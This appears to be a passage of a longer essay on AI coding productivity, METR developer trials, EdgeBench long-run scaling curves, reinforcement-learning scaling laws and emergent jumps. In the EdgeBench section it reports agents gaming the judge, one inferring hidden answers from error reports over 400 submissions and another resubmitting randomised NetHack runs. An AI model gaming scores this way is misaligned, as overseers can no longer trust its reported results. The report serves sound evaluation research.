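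Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, counting it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Because the judge and the agent come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes. The measure also depends on users noticing errors, so if engineers read less of the code, they will correct less of it and the success rate will rise. Both effects could be small, but the published figure doesn't show how large they are.

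In Anthropic's example of an "open-ended" task, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. The task was open-ended in that nobody had specified how to solve the problem, but the result was easy to check because the jobs either crashed or ran. This is impressive engineering, but it is much closer to bug fixing than to choosing a research direction, where no such check exists.

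On Anthropic's speed test, Claude's speedup rose from about threefold to 52-fold in under a year. The test doesn't rely on a judge because it is scored by timing the code. Anthropic warns against treating 52-fold as a real-world gain in training speed, since the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It considers the comparison between models more informative.

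Even this result looks different depending on the unit. If the original program took an hour, the earlier model's threefold speed-up would cut that to 20 minutes, and the later model's 52-fold speed-up would cut it to about 69 seconds. The later speed-up is about 17 times larger as a multiple, but it saves just under 19 minutes beyond the 40 that the earlier model had already saved. The same result can therefore look like a jump when measured in multiples and like diminishing returns when measured in minutes.

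### What happened when researchers timed developers

Unlike these figures, a trial by METR compared the same work done with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had strict standards and about 1.1 million lines of code each. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

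Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings. The developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free to work without it whenever they expected it not to help.

The trial has clear limits. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the main tool, before, and the models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. People who know a large project well also have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting, and they did not conclude that AI is useless elsewhere.

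An earlier trial at Google suggested that AI speeds developers up instead. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. A set task makes people easier to compare, but they can't draw on years of experience with the project. Becker and colleagues chose real tasks for this reason. They also defined the tasks before assigning them, so that developers could not seem more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

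METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier trials. A negative number means AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 96 | −21% | Wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
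| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates show a time saving from AI, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they no longer knew how long a task had taken.

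The missing tasks could hide much of the time AI saves. If AI saves 6% on the tasks that developers submit, but would halve the time on a fifth of their work that they hold back, the true saving is about 15%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, looked for the same pattern within the data. It estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. These numbers make a hidden saving of 15% or 20% believable, but they are far below the several-fold gains that Anthropic's staff report. The gap could be due to newer models, different work, more practice with agents, or staff misjudging their own gains, as developers did in the first trial.

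### How much research eight times as much code buys

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

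Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR whose colleagues don't all agree with the result, tried to work out what the extra code implies. The simplest version of the model treats research as a product of coding and everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and now produce M times as much code, then their total output rises by

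U = M^β.

If they spend half their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code as before, and Kwa infers that extra code can partly replace other kinds of work. For instance, a researcher might run five quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, other work would limit the gains. Even free and instant coding could then only double the output of someone who used to spend half the day coding, and that person would have no use for more than twice as much code.

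The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well code can stand in for other work. Code is a poor substitute at σ = 0.5 and a good one at σ = 2. At σ = 1, the model reduces to the formula above. Kwa considers the estimate robust because the choice of σ makes almost no difference for an eightfold rise, but this is a coincidence specific to a rise of that size. The last column below shows what the same equations give for the later 45-fold figure.

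| How well code replaces other work | Research output with 8 times the code | Research output with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

The rise from 8 to 45 times the code could mean anything from a modest improvement in research output to a fourfold one, depending almost entirely on an assumption that nobody has measured.

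The model also assumes that new code is as useful as old code, which Kwa doubts for several reasons. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to a factor of about 4.4, and the gain in research output falls to a factor of around two. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing long agent runs and a complete second statistical analysis to check one result. Some people may also write more code because it has become fun. After allowing for all this, Kwa's central guess is about 2.5.

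That guess is about researchers' own output. AI progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that the company's research is significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### Whether the code is any good

A program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Willison enjoys vibe coding for prototypes but thinks it fails to produce maintainable code for real products, where a developer is responsible for the result. Models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, but the benchmark counts a bug as fixed if the project's tests pass. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a note from that March reporting, in its title, that many changes that pass SWE-bench would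 not be merged into the projects. Maintainers also care about things the tests don't check, such as whether the next programmer will understand the change.

Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, although not all agreed. These are the opinions of daily users rather than the results of a blind comparison. In a more concrete check, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged, so it is hard to tell how useful the warnings would have been.

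Poor code also creates extra work mainly in later months, when someone has to change it. METR's trials timed each task only until the project accepted the work, so the results would not include any extra upkeep afterwards, or any time saved by better documentation, which AI makes easier to produce. Some developers in the second trial said that the amount of documentation and testing in their finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

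AI also does useful work that would otherwise never have happened. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The reduction in errors was real, but the time saved is smaller than it sounds, because no company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on those fixes.

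### What the model keeps from all this practice

A vibe-coding session improves a program but doesn't change the model. Neither do the overnight runs, despite the "self-improving" in Osmani's title. Osmani notes that the agent isn't learning in the machine-learning sense. Only text carries over from one agent to the next: the project's history of changes, a log of what each agent tried, and a file of advice usually called AGENTS.md. An agent that used an outdated interface can record the mistake in that file, and the next agent will read the note and avoid it.

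This counts as a lasting change to the harness, and Osmani expects agents to get more effective over dozens of rounds. But most of the notes only help with one project. Their usefulness is also limited because the model has to read them before every task, and a long file can distract it or lead it to ignore instructions. Giving the same new tasks to agents with and without the file would be an easy way to measure its benefit.

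The model itself improves only when its developer trains a new version. Anthropic has not published how much of its newer versions' gain on the speed test came from coding practice rather than from larger models, more computing power or better data. Coding practice can affect the next model in several ways, and more is publicly known about some of them than others.

Usage data is the most direct way for coding practice to feed into training. A programmer who rejects a change and explains why has given feedback a model could learn from, and AI companies see a great deal of it. Anthropic has published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. It shows that the company can study sessions at this scale while protecting privacy, but it covers how people use the tool and doesn't report on training. The feedback would also vary in quality. A careful engineer's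 decision to accept a change is evidence that the change was good, but a vibe coder may accept everything unread, so a training program would need some way to tell the two apart.

New training environments are much better documented, because KwaiKAT, StepFun and others publish their methods. Coding agents are quickly adding to the raw material for these environments. By mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million commits a week, on course for about 14 billion a year, compared with one billion in 2025. The share of projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But more material doesn't necessarily mean better tasks. If an agent misunderstands a bug and writes both the fix and the test, the test will fail on the old code and pass on the new. Environment builders use that result to validate tasks, so the misunderstanding becomes a training task for the next model.

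The remaining way coding agents can contribute to the next model is through the tools and experiments that researchers use to build it. An agent that finds the setting behind thousands of crashed training jobs has helped build its successor, even if no one trains on the session. The evidence that agents' work contributes to the next model is strongest here, but people still choose the experiments and approve the results. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck as agents produce more code, and that Claude now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Letting Claude's approval replace a person's would remove the delay, but the same model would then be writing and approving the code, and a mistake it missed could enter the code that trains the next model.

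## Whether gains from feedback follow a scaling law

When an agent works on one task for a whole day, its first hours usually bring larger gains than its last. If those gains also follow a stable formula, a developer could forecast the final result of a long run from its early results, much as laboratories forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. The most direct evidence comes from the Seed research team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The team let agents work for at least 12 hours at a time and recorded how their scores rose.

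### Twelve hours on each of 134 tasks

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 134 tasks that are too hard for any current agent to complete fully: 39 from science and machine learning, 36 from software engineering, 19 from optimisation, 19 from professional work such as finance and law, 13 from formal mathematics and 8 from games. By the team's records, a task takes a human expert 57 hours on average. In one task, the agent has to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, starting from the detectors' data.

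The agent can run tests and simulations in its own workspace without limit. It can also submit its work to a judge, a separate program that runs hidden tests and returns a score, sometimes with a diagnosis. At regular intervals the judge also scores a copy of the work without showing the agent the result, so the record of scores doesn't depend on how often the agent submits.

Five models took part: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and the whole study covers about 38,000 hours of work. On a single task the score may stay flat for hours and then leap, but the average over all 134 tasks rises smoothly. Zhu and colleagues fitted this average with a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

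S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average of the best scores a model has reached after t hours, on a scale from 0 to 100. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it. The exponent β sets how steep the rise is. The ratio of points gained to points remaining below the ceiling equals (t / t_mid)^β, so if β is 1, doubling the time doubles that ratio.

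On average, the curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in a model's scores (an R² of 0.998). It also fits the averages for each of the six kinds of task. To test forecasting, the team fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and compared it with the rest of the run. The typical error was below one point for all five models. Longer runs, in which four models worked for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two worked for 72 hours on 18 tasks, gave similar curves, with an R² of at least 0.993. But these fits used data from the whole run, so they don't show whether the first 12 hours can be used to forecast the score after 72.

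With a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.80 hours and a β of 0.97, the formula reproduces the six published scores in the table for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five models, to within 0.3 points. These values come from a fit made for this example, not from ByteDance. The last row shows the best straight-line fit against the logarithm of time, in which each doubling of time adds the same number of points.

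| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 | – |
| Log-sigmoid | 39.0 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Straight line in log time | 39.9 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 57.0 |

Under the log-sigmoid, the second 12 hours add less than two points, and the score never exceeds 55. The straight line has no ceiling and predicts a score after 24 hours that is four points higher than the log-sigmoid's. The six scores determine the log-sigmoid's ceiling only roughly, since curves with ceilings of 54 and 56 also fit all six to within half a point. Those curves predict 52.7 and 53.3 after 24 hours.

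### Why progress might take this shape

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by treating each task as a network of small pieces, each worth part of the score. A solved piece can help with an unsolved one. A program that runs makes it possible to look for bugs, for example, and a proved lemma can serve in a longer proof. Progress therefore needs both solved pieces to build on and unsolved pieces to win. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has already won. If any group of solved pieces helps any group of unsolved ones in proportion to the size of both groups, then

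dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

The rate is 0.09β when the agent has earned a tenth of the attainable score, 0.25β at half and 0.09β again at nine-tenths. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid, where x = S / S_max.

The logarithm comes from assuming that each step up in difficulty doubles the searching needed, while the agent searches at a constant speed. If the easiest level takes an hour, the next takes two and the one after that four. The level the agent has reached then grows with the logarithm of the time it has spent.

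The average over many tasks follows a single log-sigmoid only if the tasks also reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at about the same speed. That is a strong assumption for tasks that range from legal work to computer games. If the midpoints are scattered, the average of the S-curves is still smooth and may still be S-shaped, but it isn't necessarily a log-sigmoid.

Zhu and colleagues list other conditions under which the law can fail. A task may have a bottleneck, such as a proof step that everything else depends on. A few large items may carry most of the score. Feedback may arrive on a fixed schedule, such as once a day, so that progress follows elapsed time rather than its logarithm. Longer work may also make new parts of the task reachable, which would raise the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat S_max as describing the period they measured, not as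 a permanent limit. Scientific research often has several of these features at once, since a whole project may have to wait for one slow experiment.

### How much a close fit proves

Some of the agreement was inevitable, because almost any agent would produce a curve that rises and then flattens. The best score so far can never fall, and a score with a maximum must eventually level off. Even the straight line in the table, which has the wrong shape, has an R² of 0.97 on the same six scores.

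The forecast from 6.5 hours is a better test but not a demanding one. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so even a forecast of no further progress would have been off by at most about three points. The forecast also covered less than one doubling of time, whereas pretraining laws have held over many orders of magnitude.

Other S-curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid. Across all the runs, the typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.398 to 0.404 for the log-probit, log-Gompertz and Weibull curves. The straight line in log time fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717. The data therefore favour a curve that levels off, but they aren't enough to single out the log-sigmoid. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they prefer it because of their proposed mechanism.

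One way to tell the curves apart is to find where progress per doubling of time is fastest. This happens at 50% of the ceiling for the log-sigmoid, 37% for the log-Gompertz and 63% for the Weibull. By the fit above, Opus 4.8 passes all three points in under an hour and a half, so longer runs would do little to distinguish them.

The same judge guides the agent and produces the scores, so the scores don't show how the agent would do on held-out tasks. While building the benchmark, the team saw agents exploit this scoring. In a fluid-dynamics task, an agent used the judge's error reports to work out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions and earned a perfect score of 1, while the best attempt based on a physical model scored 0.165. In the game NetHack, an agent made its results more random and submitted 311 times, reaching a best score of 1,501 with an average of 484. The team revised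 or removed the affected tasks and added safeguards such as submission limits. These help, but any best-so-far score still rewards some luck and some adaptation to the judge.

To find out how much luck contributes, the team gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback record. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, and only its best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so luck from repeated attempts can't explain the whole gain.

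Part of that difference may have little to do with learning, though. Some software tasks in the benchmark require thousands of lines of code, and an agent that loses its files every two hours may not have time to finish. Another experiment, on 14 tasks, helps separate these two explanations. It compared the team's usual setup with a "Ralph loop", which repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files and has it read notes on earlier progress, much like the overnight runs that Osmani describes. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 without it, so losing the conversation apparently makes little difference if the files and notes survive.

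On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could keep a million tokens of its history in context rather than 200,000. The benefit of experience seems to come partly from the files and partly from the history the model can still read. The model's weights never change during a run, so a run on EdgeBench improves the answer to one task without making a lasting improvement to the model.

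### Newer models gain points faster

Zhu and colleagues also compared models released at different times. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts earn similar scores, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain rose about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a trend line through the two leading models at each date, the gain doubles roughly every three months. The later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so more frequent submissions don't explain the trend.

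The team calls this gain "learning speed", but a model that writes correct code faster will also gain more points in two hours, even if it learns nothing from the judge. The trend also can't continue for long on this scale, because a model that starts with 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

A newer model can help more than extra hours. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.3 after 12 hours on all 134 tasks, while GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, reached 42.1 in only four hours. Service interruptions slowed GPT-5.4's progress in the second half of its runs, but it had reached only 34.0 after four hours, when interruptions were rarer.

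The three-month doubling doesn't measure recursive self-improvement. The team tested systems that companies had already released, so the earlier models' runs on these tasks did not produce the later models. The trend also doesn't show how much AI tools helped to build these systems.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does change the weights, by making outputs that earned a reward more likely. Many of the loops that train models on code and mathematics use it to turn practice into lasting ability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI chip, studying how its results grow with computing power. Their curve has the same shape as ByteDance's, except that it starts from the model's initial score:

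R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts at mathematics problems that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C is the computing power used for training, C_mid is the amount needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

The team fitted this S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued the run to 100,000. The fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the actual curve flattened near 0.65. A power law, common in pretraining, fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. Three repeat runs of a smaller experiment suggested a margin of error of about 0.02.

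Khatri and colleagues also examined which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some formulas for turning rewards into weight updates gave a much higher ceiling than others. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the training compute. Different ways of averaging the errors or rescaling the rewards mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

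This division is not strict. The team combined its best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time. Most of the resulting versions reached a similar ceiling, but more slowly. A choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore do little to raise the ceiling of a strong one.

The ranking of two recipes can also reverse as training continues. Small batches and short answers gave better results at first but worse results in the end. A loop that picks changes by running short experiments, as Karpathy's autoresearch did, may therefore keep a change that helps early and discard one that would have done better later. The fitted curves can partly address this by estimating a recipe's ceiling before the run reaches it.

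These forecasts apply to problems like those in training. The team measured progress on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. In the main run, scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose. But with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while the score on the 1,000 problems kept rising.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the period used for fitting. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both levelled off. Cheng and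 colleagues note that Meta has also reported straight-line gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark. A run can therefore improve smoothly for a long time before researchers can tell where its ceiling is, or whether it has one within reach.

The forecasts were reliable on mathematics but less so on coding and planning. Training on mathematics sometimes improved the model's performance in other subjects and sometimes worsened it. On many tasks, the same training data improved one of two models, a Qwen and a Gemma, and made the other worse. A smooth curve in one field is therefore weak evidence about progress in another.

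Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically why both formulas can fit, but their mechanism is quite different from ByteDance's. In their model, the AI already has some strategies, and training makes it use the valid ones more often. Solving one part of a problem doesn't make the next part solvable. Both mechanisms produce an S-curve, so a good fit can't show whether a system is building on its discoveries or making better use of what it could already do.

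Their experiments are consistent with both. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in the model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, which suggests that training concentrated its answers on a few strategies. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers to the same question from the original model. Some of these strategies may be new, but one that the original model uses in 1% of its answers would usually be missing from a sample of 16 too.

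Whether progress seems to have a ceiling also depends on how it is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average scores did not follow a reliable formula. The team then rated the agents using Elo, a chess rating system with no maximum, based on which agent scored higher on the same levels. These ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for an agent to beat one with a tenth of the computing power about 80% of the time.

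The team tested these lines at 100 times the largest budget used to fit them, so they extrapolated much further than the other forecasts did. In both games the agents finished about 80 points below the prediction, which changes the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points. The predictions were close enough to be useful for planning, but two shortfalls of the same size could also be an early sign that the trend is starting to bend.

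In Craftax, the trend also reversed over part of the range, where a bigger budget favoured a smaller model. This was apparently because the agents were losing their skill at fighting as they learned to find the way to the next level. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that one law covers every environment.

### What a ceiling means for self-improvement

Each of these curves describes how one system or training recipe performs with more time or computing power. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for this later stage of training treat the starting model as fixed. Recursive self-improvement would change the starting model, and perhaps the recipe, in every round, so even a curve that forecasts one round perfectly might not forecast the next.

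For the same reason, a ceiling doesn't show that self-improvement has to stop. The ceiling depends on the model, the recipe, the tasks and the scale. If the fitted curves are right, more computing power would never have taken one recipe past its ceiling of 0.52, but a change in numerical precision, found by people, raised that ceiling to 0.61. An agent that kept finding changes of this kind could keep raising the ceiling, and its progress would look like a series of S-curves, each starting where the last one began to flatten. The individual curves don't show whether later gains would be larger or smaller, or how long the agent would take to find each change.

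A ceiling means that a fixed agent cannot become arbitrarily capable just by running longer, even with good feedback. On EdgeBench, most of the gain from running longer comes on the first day. After that, a developer would do better to change the system than to keep it running, unless a small improvement is very valuable.

*Position* (2026), a paper from Penn State, Amazon and Duke University, describes a system in which one AI agent improves the tools, notes and tests that another agent uses. Its "evolution-scaling hypothesis" holds that the best achievable performance always rises with the computing power used for these improvements. This is partly true by definition, because any strategy possible with less computing power is also possible with more, so the best achievable result can't get worse. The hypothesis adds that more computing power always helps at least a little. The paper gives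 no formula for how much, so researchers can't use the hypothesis to forecast gains as they could with a scaling law.

The experiment behind it is still closer to a self-improvement loop than ByteDance's, because the system kept its changes and then faced different tasks. The improving agent learned from 50 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and the team measured the results on another 50. Performance rose steadily as the team increased the number of improvement steps from 1 to 12. Stronger improving agents also produced better results. But the improving agent stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment doesn't show recursive improvement.

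Establishing a scaling law for recursive self-improvement would require different measurements. Researchers would have each version of a system produce the next, give every version the same budget, and record its results on held-out tasks. Results from the early rounds would then have to predict those from later rounds. The five-round comparison on MetaRSI-v1 roughly follows this design. Its gains shrank from round to round, but five rounds are too few to show whether progress was approaching a ceiling or would continue slowly without one.

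## How gradual improvement can produce sudden jumps

An ability can improve steadily while the score people watch stays near zero and then rises sharply. This can happen when a task requires a long chain of steps, when scoring is pass-or-fail, when a missing part is added, or when a single discovery improves many abilities at once. Good measurements often give advance warning in the first two cases, but jumps in the other two are much harder to predict.

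### Long chains of steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent finishes 0.6% of its 100-step jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 95% to 99.9% would be only 4.9 percentage points.

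If the per-step error rate starts at 5% and halves every six months, success on the 100-step job rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and then 73% over two years. Anyone who tracked the error rate could have forecast this steep rise. The number of steps an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of job the agent can complete half the time.

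Error recovery changes these numbers a great deal. If an agent notices a share c of its errors and can repeat those steps until they work or it misses an error, its effective success rate per step becomes

p′ = p / (1 − c(1 − p)).

The table shows the chance of finishing 100 steps.

| Share of errors caught | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
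| Half | 7% | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, learning to catch 99% of its errors instead of half raises the share of jobs it finishes from 7% to 95%, even though its basic skill at each step hasn't changed. Checking work is useful at almost every step, so a modest gain in checking could raise success on long jobs very quickly. This assumes the agent can undo its errors. It can revert a bad edit to a program, but it can't unsend an email or restore a ruined laboratory sample.

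The simple formula fits real agents poorly. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 completes 12-hour tasks half the time. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, the model would complete tasks of nearly four hours 80% of the time, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its 80% mark at about one hour. Tasks of the same length probably differ a lot in difficulty, so the model fails some short ones for reasons largely unrelated to the number of steps.

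### Pass-or-fail scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters. The paper defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

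*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability to the way models are scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right with probability p gets an n-digit answer right with a probability of roughly pⁿ. When the researchers measured how much of each answer was wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly. Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility but doubted that it explained every case.

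Later work supports part of each position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under measures that give partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that training small models directly on a task made the rise in performance appear earlier, which in some cases made it possible to predict whether a model with four times the compute would have the ability. Some thresholds are therefore real, and researchers can sometimes predict them if they know which task to test.

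A jump can still matter even if a smoother score shows gradual improvement. A program that is 95% finished may be useless, and its user sees a sudden change on the day it starts to work.

### A missing part

A self-improvement loop needs its environment, execution chain, verifier and memory to work together. Suppose three of these work 90% of the time and the fourth works 5% of the time. If a round succeeds only when all four work, it succeeds 3.6% of the time. Perfecting one of the good parts raises this to about 4%. Bringing the bad part up to 90% raises it to 66%. A team that started by improving the good parts would conclude that the loop has little potential.

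ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, offers a real example. The games come with no instructions, so an AI has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI reran it with two settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation. The model had no further training between the two tests. Its score rose because it could now remember what it had worked out.

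Supplying one missing part helps only if the others are in place. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that a handcrafted harness lifted Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, so the scores without it couldn't show which game the model was only one part away from solving.

Researchers also disagree about which part is missing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits performance on these games more than planning does. The foundation thinks perception isn't the limit for frontier models, because the harness succeeded with the same display. Both could be right if small models and frontier models lack different things. Researchers could test this directly by supplying one part by hand, for instance by telling the model where every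 object is, and measuring how much the score rises.

### One discovery that lifts many tasks

Language models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test made of visual puzzles, according to its creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, which helped with much more than puzzles. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real bugs, up from 49% for o3's predecessor.

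More computing power also helped. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a score of 87.5% for a version that used 172 times as much. The discovery made extra computing power useful for these puzzles. Such increases had done little for earlier models, which answered without this kind of reasoning.

The discovery had precedents. Researchers had shown in 2022 that models answer better when prompted to write out their steps, and OpenAI's first reasoning model scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-1 three months before o3. Someone who knew that history could have expected a rise, but probably not its size or timing.

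### Smooth averages made of jumps

*EdgeBench* gives a detailed example of the jumps that its averaging smooths out. In the gravitational-wave task, an agent running GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent worked out that its main problem was the estimated mass of the source. Its score for that part of the task rose from 64 to 89, which added about seven points to the total.

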